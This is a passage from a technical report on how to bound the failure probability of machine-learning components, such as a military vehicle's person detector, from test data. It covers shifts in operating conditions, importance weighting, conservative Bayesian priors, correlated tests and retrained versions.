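Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how much a bound from failure-free tests can weaken when the mix of demands changes. They consider the least favourable detector that could plausibly have passed, which is one whose failures fall where the tests were thinnest compared with use. If condition i makes up a share pᵢ of use and had nᵢ failure-free tests, the 95% upper bound on the pfd is approximately

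3.0 × the largest value of pᵢ ÷ nᵢ

The formula applies if the worst condition was tested at least three times. In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, one of which had only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If each class is as common in use as in the tests, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.001. If the rare class makes up 10.2% of use instead, the exact bound is 0.040, about 40 times as high.

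Adding 300 tests to the rare class, a 10% increase in testing, would have kept the bound to about 0.0022 for any shift of up to ten percentage points. If every class had received 300 more tests, the original bound would have held for all such shifts.

By the same reasoning, little of the vehicle's test would carry over to the smoky region, where smoke is 20 times as common as in the test. Even if the detector had never failed, only 500 of its 10,000 encounters would count towards the new upper bound: all 100 in smoke, 150 at night and 250 by day. That bound would be about 0.6% instead of 0.03%.

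If a condition was never tested, the detector could fail in it every time without changing the test results. Suppose snow makes up 1% of use and the testers never saw any. The pfd could then be 1% from snow alone, so no number of successful tests in other conditions can support a claim below 1%. An assessor may have good reasons to believe that the detector works in snow, but those reasons must come from outside the tests.

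This gap is easy to close once someone has noticed it. For an overall bound of 0.001, the testers need about 3,000 failure-free encounters in the right proportions, of which only 30 have to be in snow. Conditions that nobody thought to list are harder to deal with. CSIAC recommends testing according to the operational profile, partly so that the most-used functions will have been tested most if time runs out. On such a schedule, however, testers may end up dropping the rare conditions.

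### Importance weighting

Reweighting by condition is a simple form of importance weighting, which gives each test its own weight:

w(d) = probability of demand d in use ÷ probability of demand d in the test

The estimated pfd is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number of tests. In the vehicle example, the weights are 0.56 for a day encounter, 3.3 for a night encounter and 20 for a smoke encounter. The weighted failures add up to 5 + 30 + 200 = 235, and dividing by the 10,000 tests again gives 2.35%.

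This method corrects for a change known in machine learning as covariate shift. *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) states the underlying assumption that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not. For the detector, the failure rate within each condition must also stay the same. It could easily differ if the testers used white smoke from a machine and the depot has black smoke from burning fuel.

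The method also requires some overlap, because a demand that could never occur in the test has no usable weight. Researchers measure overlap by the effective sample size, which *P3O* (2019) defines as the number of samples from the new distribution that would give an equally good estimate. The usual approximation is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For the vehicle's 10,000 encounters, this approximation gives an effective sample size of about 1,900. That is still too high, because the approximation ignores where the failures occur, and most of the weighted failures come from the few tests with large weights. The standard error is the same as for about 620 encounters drawn at random from the smoky region.

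With too little overlap, the estimate becomes useless. Suppose only one of the 10,000 encounters had been in smoke, with the day and night failure rates unchanged. That encounter would have a weight of 2,000, and the effective sample size would be about 25. The estimated pfd would be 0.35% if the detector found the person in that encounter and 20.35% if it did not.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the basic weighted training method as unbiased but numerically unstable when samples are small. One remedy is to make large weights less extreme by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. This can help in training a model, but it is dangerous in a safety estimate because it pulls the result back towards the test conditions. In the vehicle example, taking the square root of each weight lowers the estimated pfd from 2.35% to below 1%.

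Overlap also shrinks quickly as testers describe each demand in more detail. Suppose the features of a demand are independent and each follows a bell curve whose average differs by half a standard deviation between test and use. Then 10,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 7,800 with one feature, 820 with ten and less than one with 40. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends selecting fewer features before weighting, which increases the effective sample size. But the weights can't correct for differences in features that the testers leave out.

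### Dividing the input space into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, carried the idea of separate conditions much further, in work that Britain's defence ministry partly sponsored. They divide everything a classifier could receive as input into small cells and estimate the probability of misclassification as

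λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong.

One method divides the input space into cells slightly smaller than the smallest distance between two data points with different correct labels, so that each cell should have only one correct label. It fits a smooth curve to the existing data to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, then runs the classifier on random points within each cell and counts the errors. Finally, it combines the results and calculates an upper bound from the variances, treating all the estimates as independent.

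A cell that contains labelled data takes its label from that data. If the labels in a cell differ, the classifier is assumed to always fail there. A cell with no labelled data takes the label that the classifier gives most often to points in it.

The method was tried on three sets of points in a square, one of them from a challenge by Siemens. A simplified form was tried on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

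| Data | Error on test set | Average error over cells | Error weighted by use | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | none |

Weighting the Siemens points by how often such inputs occur in use (the operational profile) raised the classifier's error from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

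However, all three estimates for points are lower than the error on the test set, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse points. The method assumes that the data represent operational use, and if they do, the error on a test set drawn from them is an unbiased estimate of the same probability. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' robustness to small changes in input. Another likely cause is the rule for empty cells, which counts a classifier as perfect in an empty cell even if it is consistently wrong throughout that cell. The gap is widest for the sparse data, which fits this explanation.

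The upper bounds also look too precise. They don't account for uncertainty about the labels of empty cells or about whether the data represent operational use. They match the published variances only if those figures are actually standard deviations. If the figures are variances, the first bound should be about 0.88%.

The problem is much larger for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and splitting the range of each in half would produce about 10⁹²⁵ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 6.7 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 run would take about 43 hours on one machine. They did not calculate variances for the images, so those results have no upper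 bound.

Testing only the most probable cells also leaves some conditions untested. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, and the assessor cautiously assumes that the classifier always fails in the rest, the estimated failure probability can't fall below 1%. Zhao and colleagues call their solutions preliminary and leave some difficulties open, including how to build an accurate profile for inputs with many dimensions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* extends the method and includes case studies with simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. For the person detector, a few dozen conditions that people can recognise, such as smoke or dusk, are more practical than cells of pixels.

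### How much error changes in new conditions

Small differences in how people choose test images can change a model's error rate by far more than a claim of rare failure allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

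Engstrom and colleagues re-examined the ImageNet result in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and found that a subtle bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones explained most of the drop. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points remained. The correction makes the classifiers look better, but it should concern testers, because a difference in selection that careful researchers had tried to avoid changed the measured error by about eight percentage points, which is 80 times a pfd of 0.001.

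Newer models trained on huge collections of images from the web do much better on the older tests of blurred or noisy pictures. Li and colleagues argued in *LAION-C* (2025) that this improvement proves less than it seems to, because the web is full of blurred and compressed pictures, which makes these distortions familiar to the models. They created six unfamiliar kinds of distortion, which still caused current models considerable difficulty, although the best models now matched or beat the best human observers. Whether a condition is new therefore depends on the model's training data, and testers who don't know what those data contain can't easily tell.

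### Estimating error without labels

When an army moves its vehicles to a new region, it can quickly collect video from the roads there. Labelling every person in the video takes much longer, so it would be useful to estimate the detector's failure rate from the unlabelled video.

If only the mix of familiar conditions has changed, the army can estimate the detector's new failure probability by reweighting the failure rates from the earlier test. Someone has to record how many encounters took place by day, at night and in smoke, but nobody has to check the detector's answers. The estimate is valid only if the earlier failure rates still apply.

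Recordings from a new condition are not enough to estimate the detector's failure probability without labels. Suppose the detector reports nobody during an hour of driving through a dust storm. The road may have been empty, or the detector may have missed ten people. Its output is the same in both cases, so no calculation from that output can distinguish them. Garg and colleagues proved more generally in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that, without assumptions about how the conditions have changed, estimating a classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

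They also proposed a practical method for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data from its confidence scores. It finds the threshold at which the share of labelled examples scoring above it equals the classifier's known accuracy on those examples. The predicted accuracy on new data is the share of new examples that score above the same threshold. In their experiments, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it assumes that the relationship between confidence and accuracy is the same in the new data. It also helps little when a detector misses a person, since there may be no confidence score for that person.

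A second sensor can provide some of the missing labels. If a radar finds 100 people and the camera-based detector finds 97 of them, the detector's miss rate is about 3%, provided that the people the radar finds are no easier for the camera to detect than those the radar misses. Dust that hides people from both sensors would make the estimate too low. It is often simplest to label a small random sample of new encounters, since about 300 with no failures support a pfd below 1% without this assumption.

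### Representative data in the Pentagon's guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), written for government teams that test systems during development, distinguishes between verifying and validating the data used to train and test a model. Verification means checking that the data are correct, properly labelled and sufficient. Validation means checking that they suit the mission, which includes covering the whole range of intended use and being statistically representative of it. Synthetic data must be operationally equivalent to real data.

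The guidebook recommends that developers supply a "data card" for each model that gives the source and purpose of the data, when they were collected, how developers altered them and any known limitations. Testers can use it to spot missing conditions. For example, if the supply vehicle's card listed only summer recordings, testers would see that snow might be missing.

However, the department says that metrics for how well a dataset matches the expected operating environment are "generally lacking", and that expert judgement will probably have to suffice until results from later testing are available. It also notes that there was no official guidance yet on how to meet its own requirement to verify, validate and accredit data. Bishop and Povyakalo's ratio could partly make up for the missing metrics. Testers could list the share of each condition in the test and in planned use, then calculate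 from the largest ratio between them how many of the tests still count.

Many test plans measure performance at selected points and interpolate between them, which the department also warns can make a learned model look more predictable than it is. Engineers know that an aircraft's behaviour changes sharply near the speed of sound, but no theory predicts where a learned model's behaviour will change. The objection to interpolation doesn't apply to random sampling, since a bound on the pfd holds however irregularly the failures are scattered among the demands. But an average reveals little about the worst case, which the department wants testers to examine separately, for example by having a red team search for failures.

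### Combat and opponents who adapt

Data from real combat are scarce, and many of the existing recordings come from other cameras and earlier wars. If an army could find 200 usable encounters and the detector handled all of them correctly, the 95% upper bound on its pfd would still be about 1.5%, and that bound would apply only to wars like the one in which the recordings were made. Exercises can add smoke, darkness and people lying on the ground, but the Department of Defense expects live tests of AI systems to cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. Simulation can cover more if it is realistic enough.

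A new theatre of war changes the mix of conditions and may add new ones. CSIAC advises testing at sites that resemble the user's environment, such as the arctic, the tropics or a desert. If commanders can't predict the mix but can limit it, Bishop and Povyakalo's method still gives an upper bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Suppose there are 20 conditions and none will make up more than 30% of use. About 900 failure-free encounters in each, or 18,000 altogether, would support a pfd below 0.001 for every possible mix. With no limit on the mix, testers would need about 3,000 in each, or 60,000 altogether.

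Unlike the weather, an opponent who has watched the vehicle can respond to the detector's weaknesses by making the demands on which it fails more common. Testers then have no fixed operational profile to sample. In the worked example, an opponent who lays smoke across the route raises the failure rate from 2.35% to about 10%. The smoke can have this effect even if the opponent knows nothing about the detector and only wants to hide troops.

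An opponent who captures a vehicle can run its detector on thousands of images to find out which clothing or postures it misses. Because the detector is deterministic, someone who could recreate one of the missed inputs exactly could make it fail every time. Making the detector more reliable on average doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a detector with a pfd of 10⁻⁶ in ordinary use still fails on some demands, and an opponent needs only one that is easy to reproduce.

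A red team's search shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure it finds. Neither such a search nor statistical testing puts an upper limit on what a skilled opponent could achieve. Testers can still bound the failure probability separately for each condition, such as smoke of a certain type and density, because that bound holds even if the opponent uses smoke more or less often, though it no longer holds if people behave differently in the smoke.

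Opponents also face practical limits. Smoke costs money and blows away, and special clothing has to reach the people who will wear it. These limits may keep the failure rate well below the theoretical worst case, but estimating them is a job for military intelligence, not a test site. Test results also become less reliable as opponents learn. The Department of Defense lists adversaries' responses among the causes of drift, a decline in a model's performance as its surroundings change.

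### Restricting use to tested conditions

An army can avoid some of these problems by using the vehicle only in conditions in which it was tested. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, argue that vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as a heavy truck in an open mine, are easier to develop and assess because the surroundings are simpler and there is less pressure to change the vehicle quickly.

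Salako and Muhammad define such limits very narrowly. One of their "operational slices" is driving in a city, by day, on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with one version of the software. Changing only the speed range gives a different slice. In their example, a vehicle moves between slices from one decision to the next, so the log has to record the conditions for every decision. Narrow slices make a stable profile more plausible, but they leave less evidence for each one. A separate bound of 0.001 for each of 20 slices would again require about 60,000 failure-free encounters in total.

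The obvious restriction for the supply vehicle is to keep it out of smoke. Its expected pfd is 0.44% across the other two conditions, compared with 2.35% across all three. The vehicle would need a monitor that recognises smoke and a safe alternative, such as stopping or handing over to a slower radar-based system. The Department of Defense calls this arrangement runtime assurance and warns that testers must check the monitor, the alternative and the switch between them, as well as the original model.

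The monitor will make mistakes too. Suppose it misses 5% of the encounters in smoke, and the detector fails in 10% of those. The pfd for all the encounters that the detector handles is then about 0.56%. But the detector may be more likely to fail in the smoke that the monitor misses, especially if both use the same camera. If it fails in half of those encounters, the pfd rises to about 1.05%, which is less than half of the unrestricted 2.35% but above a target of 1%.

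Armies can also monitor the mix of conditions over time. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a method that updates a system's estimated risk whenever its operational profile changes. After t failure-free tests in a condition, the method estimates the failure probability there as 1 ÷ (t + 2) and multiplies this by the condition's current share of use. A condition with 98 such tests and 1% of use adds 0.01 percentage points to the estimated risk. If its share rises to 20%, it adds 0.2 percentage points, and the operators can order more tests to reduce that contribution.

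This kind of monitoring can give an earlier warning than counting failures. If smoke rises from 1% to 20% of encounters, a vehicle that meets 50 people on a mission will probably meet about ten of them in smoke, and the change will be obvious the same day. If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the first failure comes on average after 100 encounters, and it may injure someone. But monitoring detects changes only in conditions that the vehicle records, so it would not reveal that people at the new depot wear a type of clothing that the detector often misses.

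Restrictions therefore work best on roads that the army controls, where conditions change slowly and someone can stop the vehicles when conditions do change. A nearby opponent can also exploit the restrictions. If a vehicle stops whenever it detects smoke, anyone with a smoke grenade can halt a supply convoy, and the commander will be under pressure to switch the restriction off.

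## How earlier evidence can reduce the testing needed

Before testers stage the first encounter for the person detector, its developers have trained it, measured its performance on other images and perhaps built several similar detectors. The classical formula does not use this evidence, so claiming with 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³ always takes 4,603 failure-free encounters. Bayesian inference lets an assessor give credit for earlier evidence, but it also makes it easy to claim more than the evidence supports.

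### Updating a belief about the failure probability

The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible pfd before testing. After n encounters without a failure, the assessor applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior probability of each possible pfd x by (1 − x)ⁿ, the chance that a detector with that pfd would have no failures in n encounters. The assessor then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

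Suppose an assessor believes that the pfd is either 0.0001 or 0.01, with equal probability. A detector with the lower pfd has a 97% chance of completing 300 encounters without a failure, and one with the higher pfd has only a 4.9% chance. After such a record, the assessor's probability that the pfd is 0.0001 is 0.970 ÷ (0.970 + 0.049), or 95%. This is a probability that the claim itself is true, which a classical confidence level does not give.

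In reality the pfd could be any number between 0 and 1, and few people can defend a probability for every range. Many analysts therefore choose a prior distribution for convenience. The uniform prior, which treats all values as equally likely, requires almost exactly as many encounters as the classical formula. It assigns a 90% probability to the detector failing in more than one encounter in ten, though a few dozen successes rule out most detectors that bad. Only 0.1% of the probability goes to a pfd between 0.001 and 0.002, so the prior gives very little weight to detectors slightly worse than the claim, which are the hardest to catch by testing.

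The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, favours values close to 0 and 1 and reduces the number of encounters needed to about 3,300, a saving of 28%. This saving comes from the shape of the prior distribution, not from anything known about the detector. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note that regulatory guidance has suggested such priors. They object that specifying a complete distribution adds assumptions the assessor never made, and that these assumptions strongly affect the conclusion when tests produce few or no failures.

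### The least favourable prior

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, that avoids the extra assumptions. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer.

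In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger number p. The stated belief doesn't say where below ε the probability θ lies. The worst place is ε itself, because a detector with that pfd is the least likely of the good ones to produce a failure-free record. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could lie anywhere above ε. The worst place for it is just above p, where the claim is false but the detector has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. After n failure-free encounters, this two-point prior gives

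confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence C and solving for n gives

n = ln[C(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − C)θ)] ÷ ln[(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − p)]

Reaching 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, so the tests must multiply the odds by 11. With p = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁵, each success multiplies the odds by about 1.00099, so it takes 2,421 successes to reach a factor of 11.

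| Initial confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free encounters for 95% confidence in 10⁻³ | Failure-free encounters for 99% confidence in 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 | 6,858 |
| 50% | 2,973 | 4,640 |
| 90% | 755 | 2,421 |
| 95% | 0 | 1,667 |
| Classical formula | 2,995 | 4,603 |

An assessor who starts out 50% sure of the claim saves almost no tests, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 50% more tests than the classical formula requires. The zero in the table calls for caution, because an assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no tests to be 95% sure, and the claim then rests entirely on the initial belief.

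The value of ε matters less than that of θ, as long as ε is well below p. With θ at 90%, 99% confidence requires 2,663 failure-free encounters if ε is 10⁻⁴ and 2,397 if ε is zero. If ε is half of p, the number rises to 4,793 and the advantage of using earlier evidence disappears. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that the failure probability is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about that range.

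The least favourable prior also depends on the question. An assessor may instead want the average pfd after the 2,421 encounters, to use in a larger calculation. The prior that is worst for the bound gives an average of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, but another prior, equally consistent with the stated belief, gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for another question always errs towards optimism.

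### The effect of one failure

A failure can undo the reduction in testing that earlier evidence allows. To account for a failure, the assessor must also state a lower limit on the pfd, below which no detector of this kind could go. The least favourable prior then puts the probability θ at that limit. A detector with so low a pfd would be very unlikely to fail even once, so a failure is strong evidence that the detector is not that good.

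Suppose the detector fails once and the assessor sets the lower limit at 10⁻⁶, with θ still at 90% and ε at 10⁻⁵. Reaching 99% confidence in 10⁻³ then takes about 9,310 encounters in total, compared with 6,636 by the classical formula. With a lower limit of 10⁻⁹, it takes about 16,200. With no lower limit, the assessor's confidence drops to zero and never recovers, because the stated belief is consistent with every good detector being perfect, and the failure shows that this one isn't.

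Salako and Muhammad found a less obvious form of the same problem. Their assessor has a lower limit on the combined probability of misses and false alarms, but none on either probability alone. If the log records which type of failure occurred, a single failure again permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero. Setting a separate lower limit for each type makes recovery possible, though it may take far more testing than the assessor would estimate from a pooled count. An assessor who hopes to benefit from a prior should therefore collect evidence about the best performance a detector can achieve, as well as about how badly this one might perform.

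### What could justify the initial belief

For conventional software, the strongest argument is that the program may have no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who believes this because the program has a simple function, a simple design and some formal verification. They think experts would find this belief easier to defend than the belief that a complex program has faults but almost never fails. If the expert gives even a small probability to the program being fault-free, enough failure-free tests will bring that probability close to 1. Zhao considered fault-free programs possible if the software is sufficiently simple (*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, 2016).

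Nobody can reasonably expect this of a person detector. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. Part of the error may be unavoidable, because some images don't contain enough information to show whether a person is there. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given problem.

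*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* offers a substitute for the fault-free program. It divides a network's error into the Bayes error, the extra error of the best network with the chosen architecture, and the further error of the trained network. Good development might reduce the last two to zero, and the assessor could then use the Bayes error as ε. This reduction is hard to show, because a network can fit its training data perfectly and still miss people who weren't in it. The Bayes error could also easily exceed 10⁻⁵ at dusk or in smoke.

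The framework's worked example uses a proof of robustness instead. A verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a certain distance of a correctly classified one. If these neighbourhoods cover all but a fraction ε of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use, the pfd is at most ε. θ is the assessor's confidence that the tool works and that every input in a neighbourhood has the same correct answer. In the example, the inputs lie on a line, and intervals around a few points can cover most of it. For camera images, the neighbourhoods that a tool can verify are so small that a new image will almost never fall inside one, so ε would be close to 1.

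A developer's track record is a more promising source of evidence. If 29 earlier detectors from the same process all met ε, the classical formula gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of the detectors from that process meet it. But confirming that one detector has a pfd below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 failure-free encounters, so only a developer with many long-serving products could have such a record. The new detector must also be similar enough to the old ones for the record to apply.

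Experience with the Sizewell B reactor suggests how hard such beliefs are to establish, even for conventional software. According to Bishop and colleagues, its main protection system was originally supposed to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. Experts examined the development process, the tests and an extensive analysis of the code, but could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ after a review of the whole plant showed that this would be enough. A 90% belief in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for a neural network would need better evidence than those experts had.

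An assessor might more plausibly defend 80% confidence in 10⁻⁴. That would cut the encounters needed from 4,603 to 3,564, a reduction of less than a quarter. The tests that justified the initial belief can't count towards the 3,564, because the assessor would then be using the same evidence twice. Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods of questioning experts to choose θ, then checking how much the answer changes across all reasonably defensible values.

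### Road tests with a prior

Zhao, Robu and colleagues first applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), and Zhao and colleagues extended the work a year later. RAND had estimated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues asked how a prior would change that figure. They assumed that the death rate per mile was constant, that miles were independent and that the rate could not be below 10⁻¹⁵.

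Their ε was one hundredth of the death rate for human drivers. An assessor who was initially 90% confident that the vehicle's rate was no higher than ε would need 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's number. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million miles.

If deaths occur during the test, the advantage reverses and the conservative method needs more miles than the uniform prior. For a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile after one fatality, the uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles and the conservative method 3.88 billion, even with 90% initial confidence. After 43 fatalities, a claim of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ requires 6.4 billion miles with the uniform prior and 79 billion with the conservative method. These large numbers come mostly from the lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵, which permits a prior under which a good car would practically never kill anyone. An assessor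 who could defend a higher limit would need fewer miles.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% belief on a separate safety subsystem that uses no machine learning, rather than on the neural networks. Engineers could verify this subsystem, which might simply stop the car, by conventional means. The belief then concerns the whole vehicle. For the supply vehicle, a simple radar that can apply the brakes might justify confidence that the vehicle will stop, but it provides no evidence that the camera detector detects people.

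The method is more practical for modest claims. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴ per mile and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻³, about 830 failure-free miles are enough, compared with 2,995 by the classical formula. Zhao and colleagues had in mind industrial and agricultural vehicles in restricted areas, which are much like a supply vehicle on depot roads.

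### Doubts about independence

All of these calculations treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that too. Their model has two unknowns: the pfd, x, and the probability λ that one failure follows another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, successes and failures come in runs. The probability of n successes in a row is

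(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

In the extreme case of λ = 1, this is 1 − x for any n. Every demand has the same outcome as the first, so successes after the first add no evidence.

Salako and Zhao considered three assessors who wanted to claim a pfd below 10⁻⁴ and started with 60%, 63% and 83% confidence in that claim. Each assessor gave a 5% probability to positive dependence, in which outcomes come in runs, and 5% to negative dependence, in which they tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulated, their worst-case confidence at first rose almost as fast as it would have if outcomes were independent, then levelled off, peaked and fell towards zero. Any nonzero probability of positive dependence eventually caused this fall, whereas allowing for negative dependence made no visible difference.

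A simplified calculation for the person detector shows why. It gives 90% probability to a pfd of 10⁻⁵ with independent tests, 9% to a pfd of 10⁻³ with independent tests, and 1% to a pfd of 10⁻³ with λ = 1. Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ reaches 98.0% after 2,421 successes and peaks at 98.8%, short of 99%, after about 7,000. After 500,000 successes it falls to 38%. Even a good detector should have failed a few times by then, so a perfect record is more likely to come from tests that could not reveal a failure.

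Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the model to tests with failures. Sometimes a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none would, because isolated failures are evidence against long runs. They also found that unless an assessor has a certain amount of confidence before testing starts, even favourable results will eventually reduce it.

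This pessimism applies mainly to service records, because random sampling and resets remove much of the doubt in a planned test. A perfect record is also less suspicious if testers show that their equipment registers failures, for example by running a deliberately weakened detector on the same encounters.

### Language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies related ideas to language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks follow a stated operational profile. This measure is demanding, because a model that succeeds on 99% of tasks has only a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row.

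Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a range of priors instead of a single one. They illustrate the method with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. The prior is a beta distribution, from a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and each of its two parameters can lie anywhere from 1 to 3. The estimated chance of heads then runs from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. The width of this range shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior. They report a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't match the parameters they give.

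One approach divides a language model's tasks into domains such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains such as Python and C++. It uses results from one subdomain to inform the estimates for others in the same domain, but treats domains as independent. It then weights the estimates by a particular user's operational profile and combines them into one figure, so a programmer and a lawyer can get different figures for the same model.

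Sharing evidence between subdomains is useful when some have few tests, but it can hide a weakness because the method pulls the estimate for a little-tested subdomain towards the results of its neighbours. If an assessor treated day, night and smoke as subdomains for the person detector, thousands of successes by day could make a handful of tests in smoke look more reassuring than they are. The method is also less cautious than conservative Bayesian inference, because it varies the parameters of a few standard curves instead of searching all possible priors.

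Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. They exclude long conversations and agents whose tasks depend on one another. Their result also depends on how the assessor defines and scores a failure, which for a language model is often a matter of judgement.

### Evidence from an earlier version

Each retrained version is, strictly speaking, a new component, so the old version's record is relevant only if the assessor has a reason to link the two. Zhao and colleagues expressed this link as the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one.

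If φ is 100%, the assessor can count the old version's failure-free tests as if the new version had passed them. A little doubt makes a large difference. Suppose the old person detector passed the 2,421 encounters needed for 99% confidence in 10⁻³, starting from 90% confidence in 10⁻⁵. With a lower limit of 10⁻⁶ on both pfds, their formula gives these further requirements:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further failure-free encounters |
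|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 772 |
| 95% | 1,967 |
| 90% | 2,648 |
| 80% | 3,441 |

At 90%, the new version needs more encounters than the old one did, because the assessor had a direct belief about the old version's pfd but knows the new version's only through a comparison. An assessor who could defend the same direct belief about the new version would need fewer encounters by starting again from that belief.

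A longer record for the old version can even increase the testing that the new version needs. If the old version had passed 100,000 encounters, the new version would need about 3,450 at a φ of 90%, instead of 2,648. Such a record suggests that the old version's failure probability was close to the lower limit, and under the least favourable prior, the new version is worse in that case.

Some changes justify a φ of 100%, although ordinary retraining does not. If developers only lower the score at which the detector reports a person, it will still find everyone it found before. It may produce more false alarms, which need a separate test. There will also be no new misses if the vehicle runs the old and new detectors side by side and stops when either one detects a person, provided that the extra computing doesn't delay the signal to stop.

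A history of improvement does not show that the latest version needs less testing. Zhao and colleagues (2019) studied 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, occasions when a human driver takes over from the car. Statistical models could predict the trend well enough to help plan further tests. But the trend can continue even if one update makes the car worse, and the models' predictions would not change until failures began to occur sooner than expected. Disengagements also depend on the drivers, who may become less alert as the cars improve.

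An update can reduce the average failure rate while raising it in one condition. In the earlier example, the detector failed in 0.1% of encounters by day, 1% at night and 10% in smoke. Suppose developers retrain it on many smoky images, and the rate in smoke falls to 5% while the rate at night rises to 2%. With the planned mix of 50% day, 30% night and 20% smoke, the pfd improves from 2.35% to 1.65%. At a depot with 38% day, 60% night and 2% smoke, it worsens from 0.84% to 1.34%. Whether the new version is at least as good as the old one therefore depends on where it is used, so an assessor needs a separate φ for each condition or each mix.

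Testers can avoid much of this problem by keeping their recordings. They can run the new version on the same encounters and get direct evidence about it within hours, provided the recording vehicle did not brake before the end of the 12-frame window. Comparing the two versions condition by condition would also reveal the decline at night. Developers must not have access to the recordings. Road trials and results from service are harder to replay because the vehicle's own actions changed what happened next.

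### Increasing use in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed using past operation to calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance of no failure over a limited period ahead, instead of requiring high confidence in a very low failure rate before release. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, operators start with little exposure and allow more as safe operation accumulates.

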